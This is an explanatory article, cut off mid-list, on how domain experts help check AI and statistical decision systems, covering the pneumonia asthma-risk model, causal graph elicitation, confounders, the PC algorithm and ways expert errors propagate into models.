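# Human Experts as a Check on AI Decisions: Where Their Knowledge Helps and Where It Adds Errors

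## Where experts enter an AI decision system

Organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI) to make or support decisions often rely on people with domain knowledge, such as doctors, engineers or lawyers, to keep those decisions sound. These experts explain cause and effect in their field to developers, choose and label the data, write the answers that developers test a system against, and approve or overturn its outputs. Their involvement is useful because a system can score well on its test data and still fail in ways a practitioner would notice. But experts also make mistakes, and these can carry over into the system.

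In the mid-1990s, physicians and machine-learning researchers from the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die. They wanted to identify patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that one model, made up of readable if-then rules, learned a rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

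Doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, so the researchers raised the rule linking asthma to a lower risk of death at the next project meeting. After thinking it over, the doctors said the pattern was probably real, according to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017). People with asthma pay attention to their breathing and seek help early. Hospitals tended to admit them at once, often straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A program that sent them home because of their low predicted risk would have taken away the care that kept them alive.

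The rule described the records correctly but was unsuited to the team's planned use. The models estimated P(death | findings, usual hospital care), while the admission decision depended on P(death | findings, care at home). *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) explicitly assumed that a patient with a very low probability of death in hospital would also have a very low one at home. The team had little choice, because its database held only inpatients and a trial that sent severely ill people home at random would be unethical. For asthma, the assumption looks false. Caruana notes that an insurer forecasting deaths under ordinary care could use the same model with the asthma pattern left in.

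The most accurate model in the project was a neural network, but nobody could interpret it. On one dataset its AUC was 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard statistical method. (AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor.) On another dataset the network led by only about 0.02. The team assumed that it had also learned the asthma pattern, and they knew several ways to correct that. But they could not find the other patterns of the same kind that it might contain, so they chose logistic regression for use on patients.

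That caution looks justified. Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of model on records of 14,199 patients from the project. Its risk score adds up separate contributions from each variable or pair of variables, and a doctor can view each contribution as a graph. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two effects the original team had not noticed. An expert can repair such a model by setting the asthma graph to zero or redrawing it so that asthma raises the score. Caruana warns against deleting the asthma column from the data instead, because a retrained model could recover part of the pattern from related variables such as wheezing.

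The doctors' explanation is plausible, but the published accounts contain no test of it. Caruana and colleagues give no intensive-care figures, and neither Cooper and colleagues nor *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) mentions the asthma rule. Later studies of other infections suggest that prompt intensive care may be only part of the reason patients with asthma did better. *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* covers patients with severe sepsis who were all already in intensive care. Within 28 days, 21.6% of the 125 patients with stable asthma died, compared with 34.4% of the 2,327 without asthma, though hospitals may admit asthmatic patients to intensive care at an earlier stage of illness. *Significant association between asthma and a lower risk of mortality*,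 a meta-analysis of COVID-19 patients in Spain, also found lower odds of death with asthma, including among patients in hospital. The doctors' warning did not depend on knowing the whole mechanism, because they only needed to see that records of treated patients could not show what would happen to untreated ones.

### Four jobs

Experts did several different things in this project, and it helps to keep them apart, because they go wrong in different ways.

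| Job | What the expert receives | What the expert gives back | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating causal structure | A list of variables and a causal question | Statements about what can and cannot cause what | Analysts who build the model; seldom the people it affects |
| Making labels and measures | Raw records, images or readings | Labels, a choice of variables, cut-off points, a standard of success | Developers, and anyone who later reuses the dataset |
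| Writing ratings and test answers | Questions, often with a system's answers | Scores, preferences, reference answers | Developers who train or compare systems; readers of published scores |
| Reviewing outputs | A system's output, sometimes with reasons | Approval, correction or replacement | Colleagues who act on the decision and the person it concerns |

At the meeting about asthma, the doctors were describing causal structure. Analysts record such statements as a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows show which variables directly cause which, with no loops. For example, a graph might have one arrow from rain to wet pavements and another from rain to open umbrellas. It would have no arrow from umbrellas to pavements, so closing umbrellas would not dry the pavements. In the doctors' graph, asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but it also leads to intensive care, which makes death less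 likely.

Asthma is a confounder for estimates of the effect of intensive care based on these records. A confounder is a variable that causes both the treatment and the outcome and so distorts a simple comparison between them. *Causal Confirmation Measures* (2023) gives the example of a hospital that accepts only easy patients. It will have a high success rate but may still be a poor hospital, because the severity of an illness affects both where a patient is treated and whether the patient recovers.

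The experts' work on labels and measures was less visible and accounted for more of the model. Cooper and colleagues report that clinical experts selected 46 variables from more than 250 recorded items, choosing those they knew or suspected to be related to death from pneumonia. The experts also divided the continuous variables, such as sodium level, into ranges that made clinical sense. When Caruana and colleagues gave their newer model these ranges instead of the raw numbers, its AUC fell slightly, by about 0.01.

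The clinicians' choice of how to measure success mattered far more. Ambrosino and colleagues built a series of rule sets that penalised missed deaths more and more heavily. Judged by accuracy alone, the best rule set scored 89.9%, but it classed 98.9% of the test patients as low-risk, including 422 of the 451 who died. The clinicians wanted no more than about 1% of "low-risk" patients to die. The rule set that met their standard had an accuracy of only 44.6%, classed about 35% of patients as low-risk, and missed 15 deaths.

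The pneumonia project needed few expert ratings or test answers because hospital records already showed which patients had lived and which had died. Relying on those records also hid the asthma problem. The test patients came from the same hospitals as the training patients, so a model that treated asthma as protective scored better on the test. For a language model's medical advice, there is often no recorded outcome to compare with, so developers ask physicians to score the advice, say which of two answers they prefer, or write the answer a good system should give. The physicians' opinions then become the standard for judging the model, as the death records were in the pneumonia project.

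Expert curation is the term for all these choices about a system's variables, causal links, labels, examples and test answers. A driving examiner does something similar by choosing the route for a test and deciding which slips count as faults. Two examiners can fail different drivers without either making an error, and a learner who sees only the final mark cannot tell how much the route affected it.

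Most people use "human in the loop" to mean a person who reviews an AI system's outputs, though the term covers any arrangement in which a person must supply, approve or be able to change something before an output takes effect. For example, a phone may draft a reply but send it only when its owner presses the button. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), a United States government body, describes clinicians as shifting from decision-makers to reviewers of AI output, and calls the clinician "the final filter". It adds that this arrangement assumes effective and consistent reviewers, which hospitals do not always have. Even so, legislators have begun to require human oversight for some uses of AI.

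Experts can also enter the loop earlier, by inspecting and editing a whole model before anyone uses it. Caruana was describing this role when he told the North Carolina Medical Journal that readable models put "the human expert back in the loop". Such an inspection revealed the asthma rule. An emergency doctor who saw only "low risk" beside one patient's name would have had much less information to help spot it.

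Reviewers can err by trusting an AI system too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output despite contrary evidence, or to stop looking for errors that the system did not flag. An example is a driver who follows the navigation system past a barrier into a closed road. Experiments have tested how far trained professionals do the same. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject correct algorithmic advice, as when a driver who once got stuck in traffic after following the navigation system ignores it even when it is right.

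### Why the errors have to differ

A second check is useful only if it catches some of the errors that the first one misses. Suppose that two checkers each miss 10% of errors. If their misses are independent, the second checker misses 10% of the errors that the first missed, so 1% of all errors get past both. If they miss the same errors, 10% still get past both, and the second checker adds work without catching anything more. Most real pairs fall in between. The share of errors that gets past both is the share that the first checker misses multiplied by the share of those that the second also misses. For example, if the second checker misses half of the errors that the first missed, 5% get past both.

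A less accurate checker can therefore be the better partner. If the first checker misses 10% of errors, adding a second who misses 20% independently of the first lowers the combined miss rate to 2%. Adding one who also misses 10%, but nearly all the same errors, leaves the rate close to 10%.

Cooper and colleagues counted such overlaps among five of their models. They set each model to predict survival for about 60% of the 4,352 test patients, then looked at the patients who died despite that prediction. Of the 144 deaths that at least one model missed, 58 were missed by only one model and 33 by all five. On average, each model missed about 75 of some 450 deaths, or one in six. If the models' errors were independent, all five would miss the same death about once in 8,000 deaths, so even one such case among 450 would be unlikely. Some patients probably looked well on admission and died anyway,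 which no method could have foreseen from these variables. The team also tried four ways of combining the models, and the best combination did not predict significantly better than its members.

These models used different mathematics but learned from the same records, so the rule learner, the logistic regression and the newer model of 2015 all treated asthma as protective. Another model trained on the same patients would most likely have learned the same pattern. The doctors could object because they knew how hospitals treat asthmatic patients, which none of the 46 variables recorded.

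Expertise does not guarantee this kind of independence. If a model learned from labels that doctors supplied, it can reproduce their mistakes, and the same doctors will see nothing wrong with its output. A reviewer who reads the AI's answer before looking at the case may be swayed by it. The two-checker arithmetic also counts only missed errors, while a reviewer can make correct outputs wrong. A fair assessment of a reviewer therefore includes both the catch rate, which is the share of wrong AI outputs that the reviewer corrects, and the false override rate, which is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer changes to wrong ones.

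Knowledge that the data lack is also slow to collect, as it was for the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s. These systems reasoned with hand-written rules, which their builders drew mainly from interviews with specialists. *Knowledge Engineering* (1984), a chapter on the medical program MYCIN, describes this step as a bottleneck. In *Experience Using EMYCIN*, Bennett and Engelmore estimated that the first 170 rules of an engineering adviser took about four hours each, and that the expert spent two months on the work. In the pneumonia project, the rule learner produced 738 rules in about four hours of computing, but the researchers still had to meet with doctors to find out what was wrong with the rule about asthma.

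## How experts specify causal structure

The doctors who objected to the asthma rule drew on their knowledge of cause and effect. Analysts have to ask experts for this knowledge because a dataset, however large, often fits several causal accounts that call for different actions. A hypothetical hospital with 1,000 patients shows the difficulty.

| Patients | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 5 of 100 died (5%) | 40 of 400 died (10%) |
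| Severe | 120 of 400 died (30%) | 40 of 100 died (40%) |
| All | 125 of 500 died (25%) | 80 of 500 died (16%) |

Overall, the treatment looks harmful, since the death rate is 9 percentage points higher with it than without it. But treated patients did better among both mild and severe cases. The results reverse because 80% of the treated patients were severe cases, compared with 20% of the untreated.

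Suppose that nurses graded severity at admission and that doctors then gave the treatment mainly to the sickest. Severity is then a confounder, and a fair comparison gives both groups the same mix of patients. Half of the 1,000 are mild and half are severe, so the expected death rates are:

- everyone treated: 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 30% = 17.5%
- nobody treated: 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 40% = 25%

After this correction, which statisticians call adjusting for severity, the treatment lowers the death rate by 7.5 points.

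Now suppose the hospital assigned the treatment by lot, nurses graded severity three days later, and the treatment has a side effect that makes many patients severely ill. Severity is now a mediator, a step on the way from the treatment to the outcome. The lottery made the two groups alike at the start, so the crude 9-point increase in the death rate is the treatment's total effect. Adjusting for severity would compare treated and untreated patients who ended up equally ill, which leaves out the harm the treatment does by making patients more ill.

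If nothing else affects both severity and death, the 9 points can be split into two effects. The treatment raises the share of severe patients from 20% to 80%, which adds 0.6 × (40 − 10) = 18 points at the death rates of untreated patients. With 80% of patients now severe, the treatment also lowers the death rate by 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 10 = 9 points, leaving a net harm of 9 points.

Both stories produce the same table. In the first, half of the 1,000 patients are severely ill, doctors treat 80% of those, and 30% of the treated severe patients die, which makes 1,000 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 120 deaths. In the second, half of the patients get the treatment, 80% of those become severely ill, and 30% of them die, which also makes 120. The other cells match too. More patients would make the percentages more precise but would not favour either story. Geraldo Bastías (2024), in *Credible Causal Inference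 Beyond Toy Models*, makes the general point that researchers would need causal assumptions even with infinitely many observations. A nurse who knows whether the ward grades severity before or after treatment can decide between the two graphs.

### Why data leave some arrows undirected

Causal discovery means computing which causal graphs fit a dataset, usually from patterns of statistical independence. For example, open umbrellas and wet pavements tend to occur together because rain causes both, but within rainy hours the two are independent. A chain of arrows from umbrellas to rain to pavements would produce the same pattern, as would the reverse chain, so an algorithm that has only the counts cannot rule out that umbrellas cause rain.

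A different pattern appears when two separate causes share an effect, called a collider. A flat battery and an empty tank can each stop a car from starting. The two faults are unrelated across all cars, but among cars that will not start, those with a full tank are more likely to have a flat battery. An algorithm that finds this pattern can point both arrows towards the shared effect.

Graphs that imply the same independences are Markov equivalent. *Knowledge-Informed Local Causal Discovery of Optimal Adjustment Sets* (Ahn, Leite and colleagues, 2026) defines equivalent graphs as those that link the same pairs of variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows, and have the same colliders, counting only colliders whose two causes are not linked. Both graphs of the invented hospital link all three pairs of variables, so neither implies any independence that a test could look for. There are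 six such graphs, one for each order of severity, treatment and death, but only two remain because everyone knows that death comes last.

The PC algorithm, a standard method named after its inventors Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, starts with a line between every pair of variables. It deletes a line when the two variables are independent, either outright or given some of the others. Then it marks the colliders and adds any arrowheads that follow from them. The remaining lines stay undirected, and an expert can help decide which way they point.

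One answer from an expert can settle the direction of several links. Suppose an algorithm has linked outdoor temperature to heating use, heating use to the gas bill, and the gas bill to a household's savings, all without arrowheads. Four graphs fit this pattern. If an expert says that temperature affects heating, the next arrow must run from heating to the bill, because the reverse would make heating a collider, which the algorithm would already have found. By the same reasoning, the last arrow runs from the bill to savings, so only one graph is left. The computer scientist Christopher Meek set out rules for this kind of inference in 1995. If the expert's answer is wrong, the same rules could give other arrows the wrong direction too.

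Ahn and colleagues tried the approach on a well-known dataset of signalling proteins in cells. An existing method that used only the data found no valid set of variables to adjust for. Their extended version could identify some effects once they supplied a few arrows. They took these arrows from the graph they treated as the truth, so the experiment measures how much correct knowledge helps, and an expert's knowledge may be less accurate.

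Researchers can sometimes work out which way an arrow points without an expert by assuming more about the shape of the data. *Epidemiological Causal Graph Identification* (2026) proves that, within a certain family of models, they can almost always recover the direction between a graded variable and some other common types of variable, such as counts. This does not help with the hospital table, because each of its variables has only two values and either direction can reproduce any set of counts exactly. Where the method applies, someone still has to judge whether the assumed model suits the data.

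### Drawing a graph with experts

*How to use directed acyclic graphs* (Feeney, Hartwig and Davies, 2025) gives clinical researchers a step-by-step guide to building a causal graph with experts. *Reflection on modern methods* (Rodrigues, Kreif and colleagues, 2022) describes a practical example, a workshop about online consultations where patients and staff of England's National Health Service exchange written messages. The workshop met online for two and a half hours and had 20 participants: three patients, six health care professionals, six researchers, three commissioners of health services and two industry representatives. They split into three mixed groups, each with a facilitator. One group studied whether online consultation changes how much patients use hospital services.

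The experts start by choosing the variables. They agree on exactly what the intervention and the outcome are, and Rodrigues and colleagues suggest having a participant explain the intervention to the others. Then the experts list whatever influences who gets the intervention and whatever influences the outcome. They should do this without looking at which columns the database has. The variables should be specific, such as "years of schooling" instead of "education".

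Next, the experts order the variables by time, because a later event cannot cause an earlier one. A variable that changes over time needs a separate node in the graph for each time that matters. In the invented hospital, severity at admission and severity on the third day would be two variables. The dispute about adjustment then becomes a question of which one the nurses recorded.

The experts then go through the pairs of variables. Guides recommend drawing every arrow that the time order allows and asking which ones to remove, rather than starting with an empty page and adding the arrows that somebody can justify. Tennant, Murray and colleagues (2020) explain in *Use of directed acyclic graphs (DAGs) to identify confounders* that omitting an arrow assumes there is no effect at all, whereas including one allows for an effect of any size, even a tiny one. Rodrigues and colleagues planned to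 work this way, asking participants how confident they were that two variables were unrelated. But the groups spent the time naming confounders, and the research team filled in the remaining arrows afterwards. This is hard to avoid in a half-hour session, since even 12 variables make 66 pairs.

Questions about pairs of variables are also hard to answer because an arrow stands for a direct effect, one that does not pass through any other variable in the graph. In the seminar slides *Discussion of Anne’s OCIS Talk*, the statistician Didelez (2025) notes that experts often know only that one thing causes another, directly or indirectly. A doctor may be certain that heavy drinking shortens lives but have no opinion on whether it would still do so if diet, income and liver disease stayed fixed. Past studies may not help, because they may have held different variables fixed.

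Facilitators also ask about common causes that nobody has listed. These belong in the graph even if no one can measure them, because they show where an estimate may be biased. The group that studied hospital use ran out of time at this step, so its graph includes a variable marked U for confounding that the participants could not rule out.

Software can derive the adjustment set, the variables that analysts must hold fixed to estimate the effect. Under the usual rule, the set must block every non-causal path between the treatment and the outcome, and it must not contain anything that the treatment affects. In one example from Feeney and colleagues, socioeconomic position affects heavy drinking and also affects death through a sedentary job. Adjusting for either socioeconomic position or the job removes the confounding, so analysts without data on socioeconomic position could adjust for the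 job instead. If poor diet also leads to both drinking and death but nobody measured it, no set of recorded variables is sufficient. If drinking leads people to eat more fast food, adjusting for fast food would remove part of the effect under study.

Finally, analysts can test the graph against the data. The graph in the drinking example has no arrow between the job and drinking, so the two should be unrelated among people of the same socioeconomic position. If sedentary workers drink more than other workers within each social group, the graph is missing an arrow or a common cause. But passing such a test does not confirm the directions of the arrows, because every Markov-equivalent graph would pass too. A graph with all possible arrows implies no independences, so it cannot fail a test of this kind.

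For hospital use, Rodrigues and colleagues compared the experts' graph with one they had drawn from published research. Both graphs included seven of the same confounders, such as age, income and health literacy. The graph from the literature had six others, including the doctor's clinical experience and the waiting time for an ordinary appointment. The experts added how well patients speak English and how well they can use digital technology, which both make sense for a service that depends on typing messages into a website.

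Still, the experts named only 9 of the final 15 confounders, while the literature graph had 13. The groups included general practitioners, who know that waiting times matter, so the short session probably explains some of the gap. The final list combines every confounder that either side proposed, and it was not tested. The researchers had planned to discuss the literature graph at the workshop but had to send it by email, and few participants replied. The same team drew the literature graph, wrote up the experts' graph and merged the two.

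### What form the answers take

Experts' answers have to be put in a form that an algorithm can process. *The impact of prior knowledge on causal structure learning* (2021) describes required and forbidden arrows as the most common form. It also covers time tiers, which are groups of variables arranged in time order. The examples here come from the invented hospital.

| Form | Example | What the algorithm does |
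|---|---|---|
| Required arrow | Severity at admission affects treatment | Keeps only graphs with this arrow |
| Forbidden arrow | Treatment does not affect age | Discards graphs with this arrow |
| Relaxed time tiers | Age and sex; severity at admission; treatment; death | Allows no arrow to an earlier tier |
| Strict time tiers | The same tiers | Also allows no arrow within a tier |
| Probability | An 80% chance that severity came before treatment | Gives more weight to graphs with that order |

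The first four are hard constraints, which the algorithm must obey. Relaxed tiers require the least expert knowledge, because the dates in a record are often enough to set them. Strict tiers impose much stronger assumptions. If obesity and high blood pressure are both in the admission tier, a strict rule forbids any arrow between them, although one may well cause the other.

Probabilities let an expert express doubt. *Causal Preference Elicitation* (2026) treats each answer about a pair as evidence that may be wrong and updates the probabilities of whole graphs as answers come in. Suppose the two hospital graphs start out equally likely, and an expert who is right four times out of five says severity came first. The probability of that graph rises to 80%. The average estimate of the treatment's effect is then 0.8 × (−7.5) + 0.2 × 9 = −4.2 points, a smaller benefit than the 7.5 points under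 the favoured graph. It would be sensible to report both graphs' estimates along with the average, since the treatment increases deaths under one of them.

None of the forms in the table suits an expert who knows only that one thing leads to another by some route. According to Ahn and colleagues, a 2012 method by Borboudakis and Tsamardinos accepts such statements. But Didelez had seen little practical use of combined methods in epidemiology and suggests that the "unwieldy" forms of expert knowledge may be the reason.

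### Using data to choose the questions

Analysts can use statistical tests to choose which pairs of variables to ask an expert about, instead of asking about every pair. In *Expert-In-The-Loop Causal Discovery*, Ankan and Textor (2025) propose a method that works in rounds. It tests a draft graph for pairs where an arrow seems to be missing or unnecessary, and ranks the missing arrows by how much they affect the fit of the whole model. The expert then decides which way a new arrow should point.

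In the drinking example, the tests might show that sedentary workers drink more than other people of the same socioeconomic position. The expert would then have to decide whether desk work encourages drinking or drinking pushes people out of physical jobs. Adding the new arrow changes which independences the graph implies, so the tests must be repeated. Experts complement the tests because the tests can detect a missing link but often cannot determine its direction, which an expert may know even if nobody had thought to draw the link.

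In the researchers' simulations, the method outperformed purely data-driven learning once at least two out of three new arrows had the right direction. Random guessing would get about half right, so the expert must be clearly better than chance but need not be very reliable. The researchers could count the correct arrows because the true graph is known in a simulation, but this cannot show how often real doctors or engineers would get two out of three right. The proof of concept used a large language model as the expert, along with a graphical interface designed for people.

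An unmeasured common cause would be a problem when experts are asked which of two variables affects the other. If stress leads people both to drink and to stay in desk jobs, and nobody recorded stress, the tests would find a leftover association between drinking and desk work even though neither affects the other. An expert who had to choose a direction would be wrong either way. Whoever questions the expert should therefore ask about missing common causes before asking about direction.

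### How researchers use graphs in practice

Published health studies have made little use of such tests. Tennant and colleagues reviewed 234 articles from 1999 to 2017 that reported using causal graphs, and none reported trying to check whether the graph was compatible with the data. Graphs were available for 144 of the articles. These graphs had a median of 12 variables and 29 arrows, and contained a median of 46% of the possible arrows. Only four included every possible arrow, and only eight came with citations for any of their arrows.

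More than half of the possible arrows were therefore missing from a typical graph, and each missing arrow is an assumption that an effect is exactly zero. If one of those assumptions is wrong, the software may leave a confounder out of the adjustment set. Testing the graphs against the data could in principle have revealed some of these mistakes. Tennant and colleagues suggest that researchers may not know about the tests, or may worry that changing the graph afterwards would fit it too closely to one dataset. Their sample is not representative, since they found many of the articles through citations of one graph-drawing program.

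In *Construction and Application of Directed Acyclic Graphs in Leading Medical Journals*, Deng and Du (2026) examined 72 graphs from four prestigious journals and found that researchers reported involving experts in only 11 of them. The true figure may be higher, because many medical researchers are themselves clinicians and may not think to mention their own expertise. For 39 of the graphs, the analysis did not adjust for the variables that the graph called for. Of the 67 graphs that identified confounders, 19 had at least one that the analysis left out, in 15 cases because the researchers lacked the data. In 23 studies, the researchers adjusted for variables that the graph gave no reason to include. An expert's work on a graph is wasted if the analysts then adjust for something else, though Deng and Du did not examine how much any of this changed the results.

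### Expert graphs and computed graphs compared

Few studies have compared causal graphs drawn by experts with graphs computed from data. *Constructing Causal Life-Course Models* (2023) did so using records of Danish men covering 1953 to 2017. Two experts in the field built graphs from theory, and a version of the PC algorithm that accounts for time order computed others from the data. The algorithm found some but not all of the experts' causal links, and it did especially well on direct links the experts were highly confident about. It also produced links that the experts had left out, most of which seemed plausible on later inspection.

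The agreement on confident links is encouraging because the experts and the algorithm used mostly different evidence. Both used the same time order, however, so some agreement about direction was guaranteed. The plausibility of the extra links is weaker evidence, because people can often think of a reason for a link once they have seen it, and the researchers had no true graph to check the links against. The extra links are better treated as questions for the next round of expert discussion.

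Algorithms can also disagree with one another. *Causal insights into gestational diabetes mellitus* applied 20 of them to 62 variables from 1,808 patient records and compared the results with a graph based on existing knowledge. The researchers combined the 20 computed graphs by keeping every arrow that appeared in at least four. Only 75 arrows met even this low threshold, out of 1,891 possible pairs of variables. With so few records, many real effects would be too weak to detect, so a missing arrow in the combined graph may mean only that most of the algorithms found no clear sign of one. When an expert removes an arrow, however, it is supposed to mean that the effect does not exist. Someone who merges the two kinds of graph and treats missing arrows the same way in both will leave out real causes.

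In a 2024 case study summarised in *Causal Preference Elicitation*, Gururaghavendran and Murray found that algorithms could perform about as well as expert knowledge. They still advised novices against using the algorithms, because someone with expertise has to choose the algorithm and its settings, assess the assumptions and decide on the final adjustment set. Didelez warns about the standard of comparison, since two well-known algorithms did no better than randomly drawn graphs on the protein dataset.

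Experts can be wrong, so an algorithm's agreement with them is a convenient but imperfect measure of its success. Didelez holds that the ultimate test of a causal claim is to carry out the intervention and see what happens. That is often impossible, and checking a whole graph would mean intervening on many of its variables. A new trial in the invented hospital could show whether the effect is a 7.5-point benefit or a 9-point harm, but it would leave most of a larger graph untested.

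## Errors in expert causal claims and methods that limit the damage

Experts make several kinds of mistakes about cause and effect, and a textbook network called Asia illustrates most of them. It has eight variables and eight arrows, and describes patients at a chest clinic. A visit to Asia can lead to tuberculosis, while smoking can lead to lung cancer and bronchitis. Tuberculosis and lung cancer both have arrows to a variable called "tuberculosis or cancer", which affects the chest X-ray and, like bronchitis, can cause shortness of breath.

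The eight variables make 28 pairs, of which eight have a direct link. In ten others, one variable affects the other only through a third, as smoking affects the X-ray by causing lung cancer. An expert who draws an arrow for every effect, direct or indirect, would draw 18 arrows, ten of them unnecessary. Four more pairs are correlated although neither variable affects the other. For example, bronchitis is more common among patients with lung cancer because smoking causes both. An expert who also mistakes correlation for cause would link 22 of the 28 pairs.

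An unnecessary arrow for an indirect effect in a causal diagram usually does little harm, since an arrow allows for an effect of any size, including zero. Mistaking a correlation for a cause is more serious, especially if the expert also leaves out the common cause. Suppose an expert believes that lung cancer causes bronchitis and leaves out smoking, which causes both. Bronchitis then looks like a step between cancer and shortness of breath, so analysts would not adjust for it. They would attribute to cancer the shortness of breath that smoking had caused through bronchitis.

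Experts can also be confident about things they know little about. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Learning Should Embrace the Wisdom of the Crowd*, imagine a lung specialist who knows about smoking and symptoms but has no opinion about travel. They also imagine a practitioner with broad but shaky knowledge who answers every question and wrongly says that "tuberculosis or cancer" can cause bronchitis. Others can see and fill the gap in the specialist's causal graph, but the practitioner's errors are harder to notice because that graph looks complete.

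To see how real people differ, Lin and colleagues recruited 20 participants as expert informants on the Asia network. The participants read descriptions of the variables, without seeing the network, and scored the causal relationship between pairs of them. Some gave strong scores to nearly every pair, while others gave scores that varied much more from pair to pair. Participants also disagreed much more about some pairs than others.

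The true network is known, so the researchers could have checked who was right, but they report no accuracy figures. They also do not describe the participants' qualifications. Their plots show only the strength of each score, so two people equally sure of opposite directions would look the same. The study is evidence that people differ in how strongly they answer, but it does not measure how often they are wrong.

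Lin and colleagues also compare asking an expert whether there is a direct causal link between two variables with asking only which one comes earlier in the causal order. The question about order suits people who cannot tell direct from indirect effects. It also makes some mistakes easier to detect, because an expert who puts A before B, B before C and C before A has contradicted themselves. But a correct order for the Asia network would not show which of the 18 causal relationships are direct, so analysts would still need data or further questions.

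Combining many people's answers can cancel out individual mistakes. In a simulation with five experts of differing quality, Lin and colleagues recovered the causal order of a 37-variable network more clearly when they gave the more accurate experts more weight. In practice, someone would first have to identify the accurate experts. Weighting does not help with a mistake that nearly everyone makes. If most doctors in a group wrongly believed that cancer causes bronchitis, the combined answer would be wrong too. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest looking for inconsistent answers, but this would not catch a false belief that people hold consistently.

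### Two experts, two graphs

Two experts can disagree even when neither has made an obvious mistake. In *From open science to credible science*, Dee, Kimmel and colleagues studied an experiment in an arid grassland in New Mexico, where shelters reduced growing-season rainfall by 66% for at least seven years. They wanted to know how drought affects plant growth and how much of the effect comes from drier soil. Two coauthors who were experts on the subject each drew a causal graph.

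One graph required the analysts to adjust for soil organic matter and the initial plant cover and mix of species, while the other required them to adjust for yearly rainfall, average temperature and initial plant cover. According to Dee and colleagues, both graphs were scientifically plausible, and the differences reflected real uncertainty about how the grassland works.

The estimated effect of drought on plant growth was nearly the same with either graph, at −87.6 and −88.4 on the study's scale. This similarity is only weakly reassuring, because the researchers had assigned the shelters at random, so the estimated total effect depends little on which variables the analysts adjust for.

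Nobody had randomised soil moisture, so the estimate of the effect through it depended more on the graphs. That estimate was −1.7 with one graph and 0.8 with the other. Both intervals included zero, and the wider one ran from −11.3 to 8.4. The estimates were too imprecise to show whether the choice of graph made a difference.

Both experts may also have left out something important. A sensitivity analysis can estimate how strong a missing confounder would have to be to change a result, though it cannot identify the confounder. Dee and colleagues found that a confounder explaining only 3.2% of the remaining variation in both soil moisture and plant growth could double the soil-moisture effect in the first graph. Even doubled, that effect would be only about 4% of the total effect of drought.

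### When a causal diagram does not help

Showing someone a better causal graph may correct a mistaken belief, but causal diagrams can also make decisions worse. In *How causal information affects decisions*, Zheng, Marsh and colleagues (2020) tested how members of the public use such diagrams. In their first experiment, 1,718 participants advised a new student on how to avoid gaining weight. Without extra information, 88.8% chose the answer the researchers considered correct, maintaining a healthy diet. The share was 80.1% among those who saw a causal diagram of what affects body weight, and 82.7% among those who got the same information as text.

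In the second experiment, participants answered a question about how a man with type 2 diabetes could control his blood sugar. A diagram raised the share of correct answers from 69.9% to 86.6% among people without diabetes. Among people with diabetes, 8 of 13 answered correctly without the diagram and 5 of 10 with it, but these groups are too small to show a real decline.

Zheng and colleagues repeated both experiments with new participants and got similar results. They also found that the diagram reduced the share of people who felt very confident about the weight question from 82.6% to 69.5%. Among people without diabetes, it raised the share who felt very confident about the diabetes question from 41.7% to 68.8%.

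The researchers suggest that people with prior beliefs struggle to combine them with a diagram. That fits the results, but the two questions also differed in other ways. Nearly nine in ten people already got the weight question right, so a diagram could lower accuracy more than raise it. The participants were also not professionals, and they were choosing advice rather than drawing graphs. The experiments are still a reason to test whether a diagram helps experts before relying on it. It would also be sensible to record experts' own judgements before showing them a computed graph.

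### How one false constraint can spoil a graph

An expert's mistake can lead to further errors when an algorithm cannot override it. *From Guess2Graph* (Hiremath, Janzing and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with four variables, in which one causes the other three and there are no other links. Rain, for instance, might cause open umbrellas, wet pavements and slow traffic. Suppose an expert wrongly states that rain is unrelated to the other three, perhaps because they misunderstood what the column in the dataset recorded, and the analysts enter this as a hard constraint.

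When the PC algorithm tests a pair of variables, it holds fixed only their neighbours, the variables that still have a link to one of the pair. It would now proceed as follows:

1. The constraint removes the three links between rain and the other variables, so rain has no neighbours.
2. The algorithm tests umbrellas against pavements. They tend to occur together, so the link stays.
3. It tests the same pair again with traffic held fixed. The association is weaker but still there, so the link stays.
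4. The deciding test would hold rain fixed, but the algorithm never runs it because rain is not a neighbour of either variable.
5. The other two pairs go the same way.

Step 3 fails because slow traffic is an imperfect sign of rain, so holding it fixed removes only part of the association between open umbrellas and wet pavements. Suppose it rains half the time, and that slow traffic, open umbrellas and wet pavements each occur 90% of the time when it rains and 10% of the time when it does not, independently of the others. When traffic is slow, it is raining 90% of the time, and umbrellas are open and pavements are wet 82% of the time each. If the two were independent when traffic is slow, they would occur together 0.82 × 0.82 = 67% of the time, but they do so 73% of the time.

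The algorithm's final result has three false links and none of the three true ones, so it is wrong about all six pairs. More data would not help, because the tests the algorithm ran all gave correct answers.

The constraint does this much damage because it excludes rain from the whole analysis. If the expert had forbidden only the link between rain and umbrellas, rain would still be a neighbour of pavements and traffic. The algorithm could then hold rain fixed when testing every other pair, and it would delete all three false links. Its only error would be the missing link between rain and umbrellas. Expert statements that rule out every link to a variable therefore need more checking than statements about a single pair.

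Giving the expert's opinion some weight, rather than making it binding, does not fully solve the problem. Hiremath and colleagues note that some methods subtract an allowance for the expert's belief from a test statistic before comparing it with the usual threshold. That threshold was calculated for the original statistic, so the test no longer has its intended false-alarm rate.

### Letting experts set the order of the tests

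Hiremath and colleagues propose a different use for the expert, which they call Guess2Graph. The expert's guess determines the order in which the algorithm runs its tests, but only the test results can delete a link. The procedure has four steps:

1. The expert guesses the whole graph.
2. The algorithm starts with a link between every pair and sorts the links into those the expert considers false and those the expert considers real.
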